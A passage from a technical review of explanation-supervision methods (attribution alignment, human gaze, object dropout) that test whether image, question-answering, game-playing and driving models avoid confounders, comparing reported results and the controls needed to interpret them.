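2. It searches for the region that best supports the network's prediction, then adds further regions one at a time, up to ten. It stops early if the network's confidence exceeds 0.8.
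3. If the first region lies mostly outside the object's outline, the loss penalises the support it gives to the prediction.
4. If a later region lies mostly outside the outline, the loss penalises it only when it adds more than a set amount of support.

The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75, and only at every tenth training step. The network may also use some of the background if the main evidence is on the object.

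Averaged over three networks and two datasets, accuracy was 64.1% with plain fine-tuning and 67.1% with the new method. Ross and colleagues' penalty averaged 64.6%, and a version based on Schramowski and colleagues' method averaged 65.1%. The new method's gains over plain fine-tuning ranged from 0.05 to 5.4 points, and the published table gives no spread across runs. The new method also put the most important region on the object more often, but Chen and colleagues measured this with the same attribution method they had used in training, which favours their own networks. The search slows training. For one network, an epoch took almost eight minutes instead of 43 seconds.

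They also tested a model that operates a phone by looking at the screen and choosing where to tap, which makes it a policy. The outline was the box around the correct button. Success rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, in which case the improvement would be three more correct taps.

Neither study planted a confounder or tested the models on images with misleading backgrounds. If a background shortcut works in both the training and the test images, removing it should lower accuracy, as it did for the sugar beet. The gains more likely mean that the outlines helped the networks learn about the objects. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the networks would ignore a confounder.

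### Confounders that nobody has listed

Someone who plants a confounder can mark it perfectly. Schramowski and colleagues simulated an annotator who marked every wrong pixel in their benchmark images, but in practice annotators aren't told what the confounders are.

Friedrich and colleagues simulated incomplete knowledge of the wrong feature by marking only half of each grey patch. On the digits, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 with complete masks. The gain from counterexamples fell from 20 points to 6.7, because the altered copies still contained half of the patch. The penalty's result is encouraging, but half a mask still identifies the wrong feature.

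The list of features to penalise may be incomplete. After the researchers penalised the coloured patches in the skin-lesion photographs, the attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible confounder they had not known about. Marking the lesion instead would have covered both the patches and the corners.

Inspecting attributions can expose a confounder, as it did with the agar, but it can also miss one. On Iris-Cancer, the only feature LIME identified as important came from the cancer data, even though the fall in accuracy showed that the network relied on the Iris features. In the example Friedrich and colleagues published, the Grad-CAM map for the uncorrected Decoy MNIST network did not highlight the patch.

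Ross and colleagues proposed a way to find networks that use different evidence, without needing annotations. They train a network, mark the features with the largest gradients, train a second network with a penalty on those features, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the baseline without annotations of the patches. In the last round, some of the networks' attributions returned to the patches. An expert still has to decide which network uses the right evidence.

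Planted confounders are also unusually easy to mark because they occupy their own pixels. But a driving policy that receives several frames can infer the car's speed from how the whole scene shifts between them. Masking that evidence would also cover the road, the traffic light and any pedestrians.

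## Do the gains come from the annotation or from regularisation alone?

Explanation supervision can raise accuracy even if the annotation holds no information, because the extra loss also regularises the network, stopping it from fitting its training data so closely. Researchers have tested these two possible causes, the annotation's information and regularisation, against each other in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images.

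### The claim that human attention improves accuracy

A model can often answer a question about an image without using the image. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, give the example of questions that begin with "what sport". About 40% of them have the answer "tennis", so models tend to learn that answer regardless of the picture. The confounder here is the wording of the question, and the VQA-CP dataset reveals when a model relies on it because the common answers differ between training and test.

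*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ranking loss mentioned earlier. The method fine-tunes a trained UpDn network so that the network's gradients rank the objects in an image in the same order as the human attention maps from VQA-HAT. The maps covered only about 6% of the data, but accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%.

Training the network's attention weights on the same maps did not help (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers need not use what the attention selects. To check this, they hid one object at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. The researchers concluded that HINT works because it trains the more faithful attribution, and that the resulting model is right for the right reasons. But they did not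 train a network on wrong maps for comparison.

Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, adds a penalty for wrong answers. If "bedroom" scores higher than the correct answer "bathroom", and "bathroom" depends mostly on the sink, the penalty makes "bedroom" less sensitive to the sink. SCR reached 49.2% accuracy on VQA-CP with the VQA-HAT maps and 49.5% with targets taken from people's written explanations.

They also tried targets that needed no human marks, by selecting objects named in the question or the answer. Accuracy was still 48.5%, although these targets contained only 54% of the objects selected with the VQA-HAT maps. This result should have raised doubts about the value of the human marks, but the targets aren't a proper control because an object named in the question is often relevant.

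### Wrong regions work just as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated HINT and SCR with deliberately wrong targets. They inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions became the most important, and also tried random scores. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CP. The human targets are VQA-HAT maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR.

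| Target | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, new every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

Statistical tests found no significant difference between the targets. This doesn't prove that they are equivalent, but test scores for the same method differed by at most 0.2 points between targets, compared with a gain of at least eight points. HINT with human targets and HINT with random targets were also both right or both wrong on 91% to 92% of questions, compared with 84% for HINT and the original network.

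Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the network forgetting which answers were common in training. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training data, and the reverse is true in the test data. The original network scores 41.1% on yes/no questions, which is below chance. HINT raises this to 65.2% with human targets and 66.9% with fixed random targets. On questions that need neither a yes/no answer nor a number, accuracy hardly changes (from 47.2% to 47.5% with human targets). Anything that weakens the bias towards "no" will therefore raise overall accuracy.

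If so, the same methods should lower accuracy where the habit is useful. On VQAv2, whose common answers are the same in training and validation, accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5% with every target. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on this dataset, but they had also fine-tuned on questions without maps.

Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the annotations and used this loss:

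L = BCE( P(A), A_gt ) + λ · BCE( P(A), 0 )

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats every possible answer as a separate yes/no prediction. P(A) is the list of predicted scores, and A_gt is the list of correct scores. The first term pulls the correct answer's score towards 1, and the second pulls every score towards 0, even when the network is right. Test accuracy was between 48.2% and 48.9%, about as high as with human targets.

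It is not obvious why this loss should help. Suppose it covers the whole training set with λ = 1, and an answer is correct for a fraction q of the examples that the network cannot tell apart. Then the score that minimises the loss is q/2. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so a fully trained network would still answer "no". The gain probably comes from briefly disturbing an already trained network, since Shrestha and colleagues report results from the eighth epoch. Such a gain depends heavily on when training stops.

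A random target could not correct every confounder. In the two-feature car, random masks would penalise the light as often as the lamp, so the two weights would stay equal. However strong the penalty, the car would brake with probability 0.50 when the lamp fails, compared with 0.98 for a correct mask. In VQA-CP, the confounder is in the question and all the targets are in the image, so even the human target does not mark it. The tie between human and random targets is strong evidence against the original interpretation of HINT and SCR, but it does not show that annotation is useless when it can identify the wrong feature.

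The two methods also did not align the attributions very well. With human targets, HINT's rank correlation with the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10, and random targets achieved half of that. SCR matched the human targets slightly better after training on inverted targets than after training on the human ones. Shrestha and colleagues also found that 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. The experiment therefore does not show what a closer match would achieve.

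Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy because they expect a well-grounded model to do well on both training and test data. Reporting it is useful, but it is too strict a test of the model's reasons, because a model that gives up a working shortcut can also lose accuracy, as happened with the sugar beet.

### A method that fails with random annotations

Ying, Hase and Bansal designed VisFIS with this criticism in mind. It combines an alignment loss with training on altered images. They tested it on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact object outlines, GQA has photographs in which the program that generated the questions also identified the relevant objects, and VQA-HAT has the human maps.

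Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their opening words and split the groups unevenly between the training and test data to create a shifted test. They chose their settings on unshifted data. On VQA-HAT, they left out yes/no and counting questions, which removes the main source of HINT's gain on VQA-CP.

The study also included a baseline that needs no annotation, which trains the network to answer from a new random selection of objects each time. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests with UpDn.

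| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random masking | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| Wu and Mooney's loss | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

The earlier methods do no better than Shrestha and colleagues would predict. Ying and colleagues tested five of them, and only one significantly beat the better of the two unsupervised baselines, and only on GQA. VisFIS beat that baseline on all three datasets. With random annotations, it was less accurate than a model trained only on answers.

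The result with random annotations is less decisive than it looks. VisFIS trains the model to answer from the marked objects alone, so random marks that never change teach it to connect answers with unrelated objects. A control that damages the model is easy to beat. Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one part of the loss at a time on CLEVR-XAI:

| Part of the loss with random annotations | Accuracy under shift |
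|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Answering from the important objects (sufficiency) | 36.7% |
| Matching the attribution (alignment) | 39.6% |
| Being unsure without the important objects (uncertainty) | 41.9% |
| Low attribution on unimportant objects | 44.2% |

Most of the damage comes from the sufficiency term. The penalty on unimportant objects works just as well with random marks, so its contribution may come from regularisation alone. The alignment term, however, needs correct marks, which is the best evidence here that the content of an attribution target matters.

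Random masking, the harder control, accounts for 2.3 points of VisFIS's seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI, which leaves 4.7 points for the annotation. VisFIS beats the better unsupervised baseline by 3.1 points on GQA and by 1.9 on VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets where people marked the images. The 95% confidence intervals for VQA-HAT extend more than a point either way, so the evidence is weakest for human annotations, the kind of target an expert would supply.

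The size of the gain also depends on how the questions are split. When Ying and colleagues made three new random splits of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat answer-only training by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points, less than half of the original gain. They did not report random masking on these splits. If random masking again added 2.3 points, the annotation would account for little of the gain.

With LXMERT, a pretrained network, VisFIS raised shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 73.8% to 74.8%. HINT reached 74.6%, and random annotations lowered accuracy to 71.8%. Here too the annotation seems to matter, but a pretrained network gains much less from it.

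### Targets that mark the wrong object

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame part of the weak results on faulty training data, because the detector that lists the objects in each image makes mistakes. In the GQA experiments, it correctly detected every relevant object for only 30% of the training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, a target based on location still marks the cow's box as the reason for answering "cow". Matching by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of these also had the right content.

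Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training inputs and tested on questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. The table shows how much each method gained or lost on shifted questions compared with UpDn trained on the same inputs without an attribution loss.

| Method | Usual conditions | Corrected conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 points | +6.3 points |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 points | +3.6 points |
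| SCR | −0.3 points | +1.8 points |
| HINT | −1.4 points | +1.6 points |

Even attention alignment, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found ineffective, helps under these conditions. Reich and Schultz also kept the corrected inputs but switched from content-based targets back to location-based ones. All four methods then did worse on the same questions, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Since only the targets changed, this supports the view that the gains come from the annotation. The targets also differed in form, however, because matching by location gives graded scores while matching by content gives only high or low ones. The corrections also require a verified list of what each image contains, which a driving policy's recordings would not normally include.

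### Agreement with human marks is not enough

Ying and colleagues also asked whether models that agree more with the marks are more accurate. Across their CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average agreement and accuracy was only 0.14 (±0.19). VisFIS was far more accurate under shift than the network trained only on answers, but it agreed less with the marks, with a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29.

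A clearer relationship appeared when they sorted four million individual predictions by how faithful the attributions were, which they measured in two ways. If the attributions are faithful, the network's confidence should stay about the same when it is given only the objects with the highest attribution, and should fall when it is given everything except those objects.

Among the most faithful attributions, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement with the human marks to about 90% at the highest. Among the least faithful, agreement had almost no relation to correctness. In one example, an unfaithful attribution for a photograph of food closely matched the human marks, but the answer, "hot dog", was wrong.

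Ying and colleagues caution that these correlations need not be causal. A simple image might produce both a correct answer and a close match. The correlations are still a practical reason to test faithfulness first.

### Metrics for the right reasons

Ying and colleagues tested whether three "right reason" metrics could predict, from ordinary test data, how well a model will cope when conditions change. The metrics were accuracy when only the important objects are visible, confidence when only the unimportant ones are visible, and whether the answer stays the same when unimportant objects change. The team fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 networks, used it to predict the accuracy of ten others under the changed conditions, and repeated this 10,000 times with different splits of the networks.

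Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy. Adding the three metrics lowered the correlation to 0.852, while adding the network's average confidence raised it to 0.907. In further tests, adding the metrics lowered the correlation from 0.850 to 0.846 on VQA-HAT and from 0.898 to 0.859 with LXMERT, but raised it slightly on GQA, from 0.859 to 0.875.

Training on altered images in itself improves scores on these metrics. Random masking, which uses no annotation, raised accuracy when only the important objects were shown from 48.8% to 73.6%. VisFIS reached 76.7%. Most of the improvement on this "right reason" metric therefore did not require annotation.

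The shifted tests may also be at fault. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether correct answers on such tests relied on the relevant objects. On a shifted version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but 29.7 points of this came from poorly grounded answers. The proportions for LXMERT were similar. Some of these answers may have used relevant objects that the annotation missed, but that is unlikely to explain poor grounding in two thirds of the correct answers.

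Reich and Schultz argue that a correct answer should require both the right evidence and the right reasoning about it. A model can therefore improve its grounding without gaining accuracy, and it can score higher on a test that allows shortcuts even if its grounding has not improved. So HINT's original gain did not establish better grounding, and the failure of "right reason" metrics to predict shifted accuracy does not prove that they measure nothing useful.

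### The controls a study needs

Adding an attribution loss gives the model information from the expert, but it also changes several other things. Each of these could explain a gain, so each needs its own comparison.

| Control | What a tie with the real annotation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random target | Any attribution loss of this kind would have helped |
| Uniform target | Spreading attribution evenly was enough |
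| Central target | The model needed only the usual layout of the scene |
| Regulariser without annotation | Fitting the training data less closely was enough |

Random targets should resemble real ones. Human maps usually consist of a few smooth patches, while independent random scores are scattered over the image, so a network might respond differently to them for reasons unrelated to their content. Swapping human maps between examples keeps their shapes and breaks only their link with the decision. A study should also try random targets that change during training, because fixed targets can teach false associations, as they did in VisFIS.

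A uniform target is not a neutral control. With the cosine loss in the two-feature car, a target of (1, 1) gives the mixed policy (2, 2) a perfect score and the correct policy (4, 0) only 0.71. An annotation could beat this control just because the control encourages using the lamp.

The central target is a demanding control for images and gaze, as the close match between a plain central map and the human maps in VQA-HAT suggests. For a game or a fixed camera, the average of all the expert's gaze maps would be harder still to beat, since it includes everything about where the expert usually looks and nothing about the current decision. (Pani and colleagues include uniform and central targets in their robot experiments.)

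The regulariser has to be about as strong as the attribution loss. Using the same λ does not ensure this, so training accuracy is a better guide. HINT lowered it from 84.0% to 73.9%, so a fair alternative should be allowed to lower it by about ten points too. For a policy, the equivalent measure is the error in predicting the expert's recorded actions. Each control should also have its λ and stopping point tuned separately, using data kept apart from the final test.

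These comparisons are most informative when the confounder is misleading in the test, as it was in the film reviews with reversed punctuation. They also need several random splits, because the same baseline's accuracy on CLEVR-XAI ranged from 36.8% to 58.8% across splits, a far larger difference than any method made.

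## Does matching human gaze improve game-playing and driving policies?

Researchers can add a misleading cue to a game, much as they do to images for a classifier, and then compare game scores instead of accuracy. A game is a harder test because the policy's own mistakes can lead it into positions the expert never reached.

### A confounder printed on the screen

Most of the evidence comes from the confounded Atari games of de Haan and colleagues, in which the expert's previous action is printed as a number in the lower left of each image. Players often hold a key down for many frames, so the number predicts most of the expert's actions. When the trained policy plays alone, the number shows the policy's own last action, so copying it just repeats that action. The difference in score between policies trained with and without the number measures the harm it causes.

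Ordinary games can mislead a policy in a similar way. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trained policies for Pong with and without the score visible. The policy trained with the score did poorly whether or not it was visible during play, while the policy trained without the score coped with both versions.

### Gaze as an extra input

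*AGIL* (2018), the earliest of these methods, gives the policy a predicted map of human gaze. It trained two networks on 1,335 minutes of play from three amateurs across eight games. The gaze network predicts where a player would look, using the last four frames and an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving. The predicted map masks the image on one of the policy network's two paths.

The gaze network's predictions are fairly specific to the player it was trained on. When the researchers tested it on a different player, the correlation between its predictions and the real gaze fell from 0.478 to 0.387.

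Saran and colleagues tested whether the gaze itself produced AGIL's gains by feeding the plain image into both paths of its network. This version also beat ordinary behaviour cloning. They attribute much of AGIL's improvement to the extra parameters in its larger network and to the gaze information available during play.

The predicted gaze map may also help by giving the policy information about motion that plain cloning lacks. The gaze network takes four frames as input, while the policy takes only one, and a single frame doesn't show which way a bullet is flying. This extra information would improve play even if the policy had learned nothing about the player's reasons.

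*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) describes GRIL, which predicts gaze as a second output alongside the action. GRIL completed more tasks than plain cloning and took more efficient paths. It also learned to look to one side before turning that way, as the demonstrators did. This kind of gaze may reflect a turn the person has already chosen rather than the evidence for choosing it.

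### Gaze as a coverage loss

Saran and colleagues' own method, CGL, uses gaze only in training. It penalizes the network for missing places where the player looked. This penalty has the same form as the attention loss that Pani and colleagues later used for robots, but CGL applies it to the last convolutional layer.

They tested CGL on 20 games, using recordings made by Zhang and colleagues. With 15 minutes of play per game, CGL improved on cloning by an average of 95.1%, compared with 10.1% for AGIL, and raised the score in 19 games. With 300 minutes, it raised the score in all 20, by an average of 86.2%.

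They also ran a control that most later work lacks, replacing the gaze maps with maps of what was moving on the screen. They tested this in a version of cloning that has to infer the expert's actions from the images. The gains were smaller than with gaze, especially with 300 minutes of data. Gaze therefore seems to contribute something beyond marking the moving objects, though motion maps are not random and could be useful targets themselves.

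CGL helped less in the confounded games. Printing the previous action lowered the average score by 47.8% with plain cloning and by 34.0% with CGL, so CGL prevented a little under a third of the drop. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only when none of the layer's filters respond strongly where the player looked, so a few filters can prevent it while the others respond to the printed number.

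When Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested CGL on their own recordings, it improved on cloning by only 1.4% in normal games and 0.8% in confounded ones. The two studies differ in their demonstrations and training details, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Cloning's baseline score probably plays a part, because they had found that plain cloning did poorly on the older recordings, and a low baseline makes the same gain in points a larger percentage.

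### Dropping objects without using gaze

OREO, the method of Park and colleagues, makes a useful comparison because it addresses the same problem with no human annotation. It has two stages:

1. A separate network learns to compress the game images into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. While the policy trains, the software picks codes at random with probability 0.5 and blanks every cell that has one of them. Whole objects disappear together.

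Ordinary dropout blanks units independently, so the policy can often still read the printed number from the remaining units. OREO sometimes removes the whole number, which forces the policy to choose an action from the rest of the picture.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 confounded games with demonstrations from a trained game-playing agent. They scaled scores so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The mean score was 73.2% with plain cloning, 79.0% with ordinary dropout and 105.6% with OREO. The median rose much less, from 44.1% with plain cloning to 51.2% with OREO, so a few games account for much of the gain.

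OREO encourages the policy to use every object, whether or not the object matters. Like random masks in the two-feature car, it could stop a policy from relying on the lamp alone, but it could never make the policy favour the light. Human gaze could provide that preference.

### GABRIL on 15 games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared all these methods with GABRIL, which trains the encoder's activations to follow the gaze map. For every method and game, they trained eight models from different random starting points and evaluated each with 100 random seeds, in both the normal and the confounded version. They report each method's gain over behaviour cloning (BC):

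gain = (score of the method − score of BC) / score of BC

The table gives the average gain over the 15 games, with the median in brackets.

| Method | How it uses gaze | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −11.8% (−6.1%) | −1.4% (−0.3%) |
| AGIL | Second input path | 3.5% (6.2%) | 8.0% (7.2%) |
| Contrastive | Loss on blurred images | 1.3% (1.2%) | 0.6% (−0.3%) |
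| CGL | Coverage loss | 1.4% (0.1%) | 0.8% (−1.3%) |
| GRIL | Second output | 5.2% (1.8%) | 12.8% (8.6%) |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Drops less near the gaze | 9.6% (7.1%) | 17.9% (15.8%) |
| OREO | None | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
| GABRIL | Loss on activations | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| GABRIL with OREO | Loss on activations | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | Both | 22.7% (21.2%) | 32.7% (27.0%) |

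In the normal games, OREO matches GABRIL without gaze data, so gaze is not necessary for a gain of this size. The two methods help in different games, though, and work better together. In the confounded games, GABRIL's gain is more than twice as large as OREO's, and it beats cloning in 14 of the 15 games, although by only 0.1% in UpNDown.

The best combination needs predicted gaze during play because its dropout relies on it. GABRIL with OREO doesn't need gaze during play, and its average gains are only 0.8 and 3.4 points lower.

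### How much of the damage remains

In the confounded games, the number lowers the cloned policy's score, so GABRIL could beat cloning and still rely on the number. The table shows how much closer GABRIL brings the score to what cloning achieves in the normal game.

| Game | Cloning, normal | Cloning, confounded | GABRIL, confounded | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,602 | 92% |
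| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 | 44% |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 437 | 37% |
| Phoenix | 2,898 | 1,638 | 2,007 | 29% |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 9,166 | 0% |

Across all 15 games, GABRIL recovers a median of 44% of the loss. It recovers the whole loss in Asterix, Breakout, Freeway and Seaquest, though the number had hurt cloning only slightly in Freeway.

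Even these shares overstate how much GABRIL reduces the confounder's effect, because GABRIL also plays better than plain cloning when there is no number. It scores 1,123 in the normal version of DemonAttack, and printing the number lowers its score by 61%, while plain cloning's score falls by 64%. By this comparison, GABRIL plays DemonAttack better but is barely less affected by the confounder.

Comparing each method's score in the confounded games with its score in the normal games separates resistance to the number from general skill. On average over the 15 games, the number lowers the score of plain cloning by 30%, OREO by 31%, CGL by 30% and GABRIL by 22%. OREO's gain in the confounded games therefore seems to come from better play in general. GABRIL does reduce the loss, but only by about a quarter compared with plain cloning.

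This is reasonable evidence that GABRIL's policies depend less on the number. It doesn't show that the expert's gaze was responsible, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not train GABRIL on random gaze, on gaze swapped between frames or on a fixed average map. OREO's result suggests that regularisation alone is not enough. But GABRIL's penalty moves activation away from places where players seldom look, and the lower left corner is probably one of them in most games. A fixed map that was bright in the middle and dark in the corners might have the same effect. Until someone tests this, we can't tell whether the policies learned what the player looked at in each frame or just learned to ignore the edge of the screen.

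The design also favours gaze because the players probably never saw the number, which was added to the training images, so it could not have drawn their eyes. In a real car, a flashing dashboard lamp could draw the driver's eyes.

### Blurred images for a driving policy

Driving simulators offer a more realistic test, since the misleading evidence isn't confined to one corner of the image. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) began with an existing driving policy that showed signs of causal confusion. It sometimes failed to start again after a red light, and sometimes started on red when the oncoming traffic moved. They blurred different parts of the image to see which ones changed the policy's output. In one red-light scene, the most influential region was the base of the traffic light.

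Seven licensed drivers wore virtual-reality headsets with eye trackers and drove in the simulator, which produced about 70 minutes of usable data. The researchers combined each driver's fixations over the previous 15 seconds into a map. They then fine-tuned the policy with a triplet loss:

L = max( ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖² + α, 0 )

Here f is the network's internal representation, x is the original image, x⁺ is a copy blurred where the driver did not look, and x⁻ is a copy blurred where the driver looked. The loss is zero when blurring the regions the driver looked at changes the representation more than blurring the rest does, by at least the margin α.

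The table in the longer version of the paper by Biswas and colleagues lists the two losses separately. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The overlap measures how closely the regions that influence the policy match the drivers' gaze maps, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Fine-tuning data and loss | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
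|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human driving, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human driving, action and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and automated driving, action loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automated driving, both losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automated driving with artificial gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The fairest comparison is between the scores of 7.81 and 9.61, where only the gaze loss differs. The relative gain is 23%, but the policy still drives badly, and 1.8 points on a test of 36 routes is a small difference to rely on without repeated training runs. The comparison also lacks a version that blurs randomly chosen regions, which would show whether training on any blurred images has this effect.

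The policy that matches human gaze most closely drives worst. This can happen because the gaze loss alone gives the policy no information about which action to take, and training on 70 minutes of driving from a handful of routes can overwrite what it had already learned. Biswas and colleagues attribute the low scores in both rows that use only human driving to this kind of forgetting. The result rules out using the gaze match as a measure of driving ability.

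The last row uses artificial gaze, which a simple program places on objects in the scene, usually giving priority to the car ahead, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The policy trained with it drove best, although its overlap was no higher than the original policy's. Biswas and colleagues suggest that artificial gaze is a cleaner guide to the causes than real gaze, which wanders. But the demonstrations in this row also came from a different driver, so the choice of gaze may not explain the whole difference.

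The overlap measurement blurs the image in the same way as the training does, and it uses the same human-driven routes that supplied the gaze. A different test of influence, run on new routes, could show a smaller improvement.

### GABRIL's driving results

For their driving recordings, Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten tasks that seemed most likely to lead to causal confusion. GABRIL improved the driving score over cloning by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and by 8.5% on unseen routes with other combinations of weather and light. It beat every other gaze method in the comparison. The next best, the contrastive method of Biswas and colleagues, takes longer to train because it also has to process the blurred images.

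The driving score is a percentage, so these gains are probably percentage points. When Gong and colleagues later trained GABRIL and cloning on the same recordings, GABRIL led by 7.4 points on seen routes and 7.7 on unseen ones. Their result is useful support because the original comparison has a serious weakness. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one driving model per method, compared with eight per game in Atari. Testing that model on 40 routes reduces the effect of chance during driving, but a different starting point in training could still have produced a noticeably better or worse driver. They also left out OREO because it trained too slowly, so we don't know whether a method without gaze would have matched GABRIL in driving, as it did in the normal games.

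Gong and colleagues' scores also give a rough measure of how well each method resists a planted confounder. Adding icons for the previous action to the images hurt GABRIL almost as much as cloning on seen routes, where GABRIL lost 14.5 points and cloning lost 15.0. On unseen routes, GABRIL lost only 0.2 points and cloning lost 3.4, but cloning had scored just 12.2 without the icons. GABRIL still drove better than cloning when the icons were present.

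The attention maps on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' project page show a behavior-cloned driving policy responding to the crossing road's traffic lights, while GABRIL responds to the oncoming cars and the light ahead. These maps come from the encoder's activations, which GABRIL trains directly, so we would expect them to match human gaze well. A better test would be to cover the crossing road's lights and check whether the cloned policy still makes the same decision.

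### Marked objects in reinforcement learning

Explanation supervision can also guide an agent that learns from the game's score instead of from an expert's actions. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* added human visual explanations to training in which a person gives the agent feedback. Concept-PPO, a more recent method described in *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), needs no person present while the agent learns.

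An agent of this kind produces new frames throughout training, and nobody can annotate them all. Ji and colleagues therefore annotate a small set of game screens and train a network, the attention guider, to produce the same annotations for new screens. The agent divides each screen into patches, for example 336 of 10 × 10 pixels. It estimates which patches matter and which concept each one shows, such as "ball" or "opponent". The loss is

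L = L_rl + ψ · ( ‖m − m_guide‖² + λ‖A − A_guide‖² )

where L_rl is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, m marks the important patches and A links patches to concepts. The terms labelled "guide" are the attention guider's targets, and the concept penalty covers only the unmasked patches.

The table compares the average score over five test episodes with that of an ordinary agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO.

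| Game | Ordinary PPO | Concept-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 |

Scores rose in five of the six games, by between 18% and 76%. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that attention guidance helps the agent ignore distractions. However, Concept-PPO also has a different network, with attention layers the ordinary agent lacks. The gain could come from the network, as part of AGIL's did. Setting ψ to zero in the same network would have tested this. Five episodes are also very few. In Assault, the difference of 563 points is smaller than the reported spread of either agent's scores.

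The agent's explanations agreed with what people considered important. In a survey of 30 people covering three games, most respondents' views of which objects the agent was focusing on were compared with most respondents' views of which objects were important. The two sets of objects were identical in two games and matched by two thirds in BattleZone. But the agent had been trained to highlight objects that annotators chose, so this confirms only that its attributions are plausible.

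Ji and colleagues also argue that the explanations are faithful, because the action is calculated directly from the concept scores. The agent averages each concept's score over all the patches before it chooses an action. If the scores matched the annotation perfectly, the average for "ball" would depend on how many patches the ball covered and hardly at all on where it was. That isn't enough information to play Pong, yet the agent wins nearly every point. The scores must therefore encode the ball's position in small deviations from the annotation. So the agent does attend to the ball, but it chooses its move using a detail that the annotation leaves out.

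### Repeating the last action

Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL is not designed to address the copycat problem, a form of confusion over time in which a policy infers its last action from recent frames and repeats it. The confounded Atari test makes this problem spatial by showing the previous action in a few corner pixels, which a gaze map can mark as irrelevant. In ordinary video, the previous action is visible in how things have moved between frames.

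In Breakout, for instance, a policy that receives several frames can infer that the paddle has just moved left. If the player tends to keep moving in the same direction, "continue left" is usually the right prediction, but it fails when the player has to turn back to meet the ball. The player looks at the ball and sometimes at the paddle, so a gaze map may highlight the pixels that reveal the last action. In that case, even matching the map perfectly would not keep the policy from copying the last action.

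Giving the policy a single frame removes this information. Park and colleagues did so in their main experiments to isolate the confusion caused by objects on the screen, though they report that OREO also helps with several frames. But a single frame also doesn't show which way the ball is moving, which a good player needs to know. With several frames, the useful and misleading evidence come from the same pixels and differ only in how the policy combines the frames.

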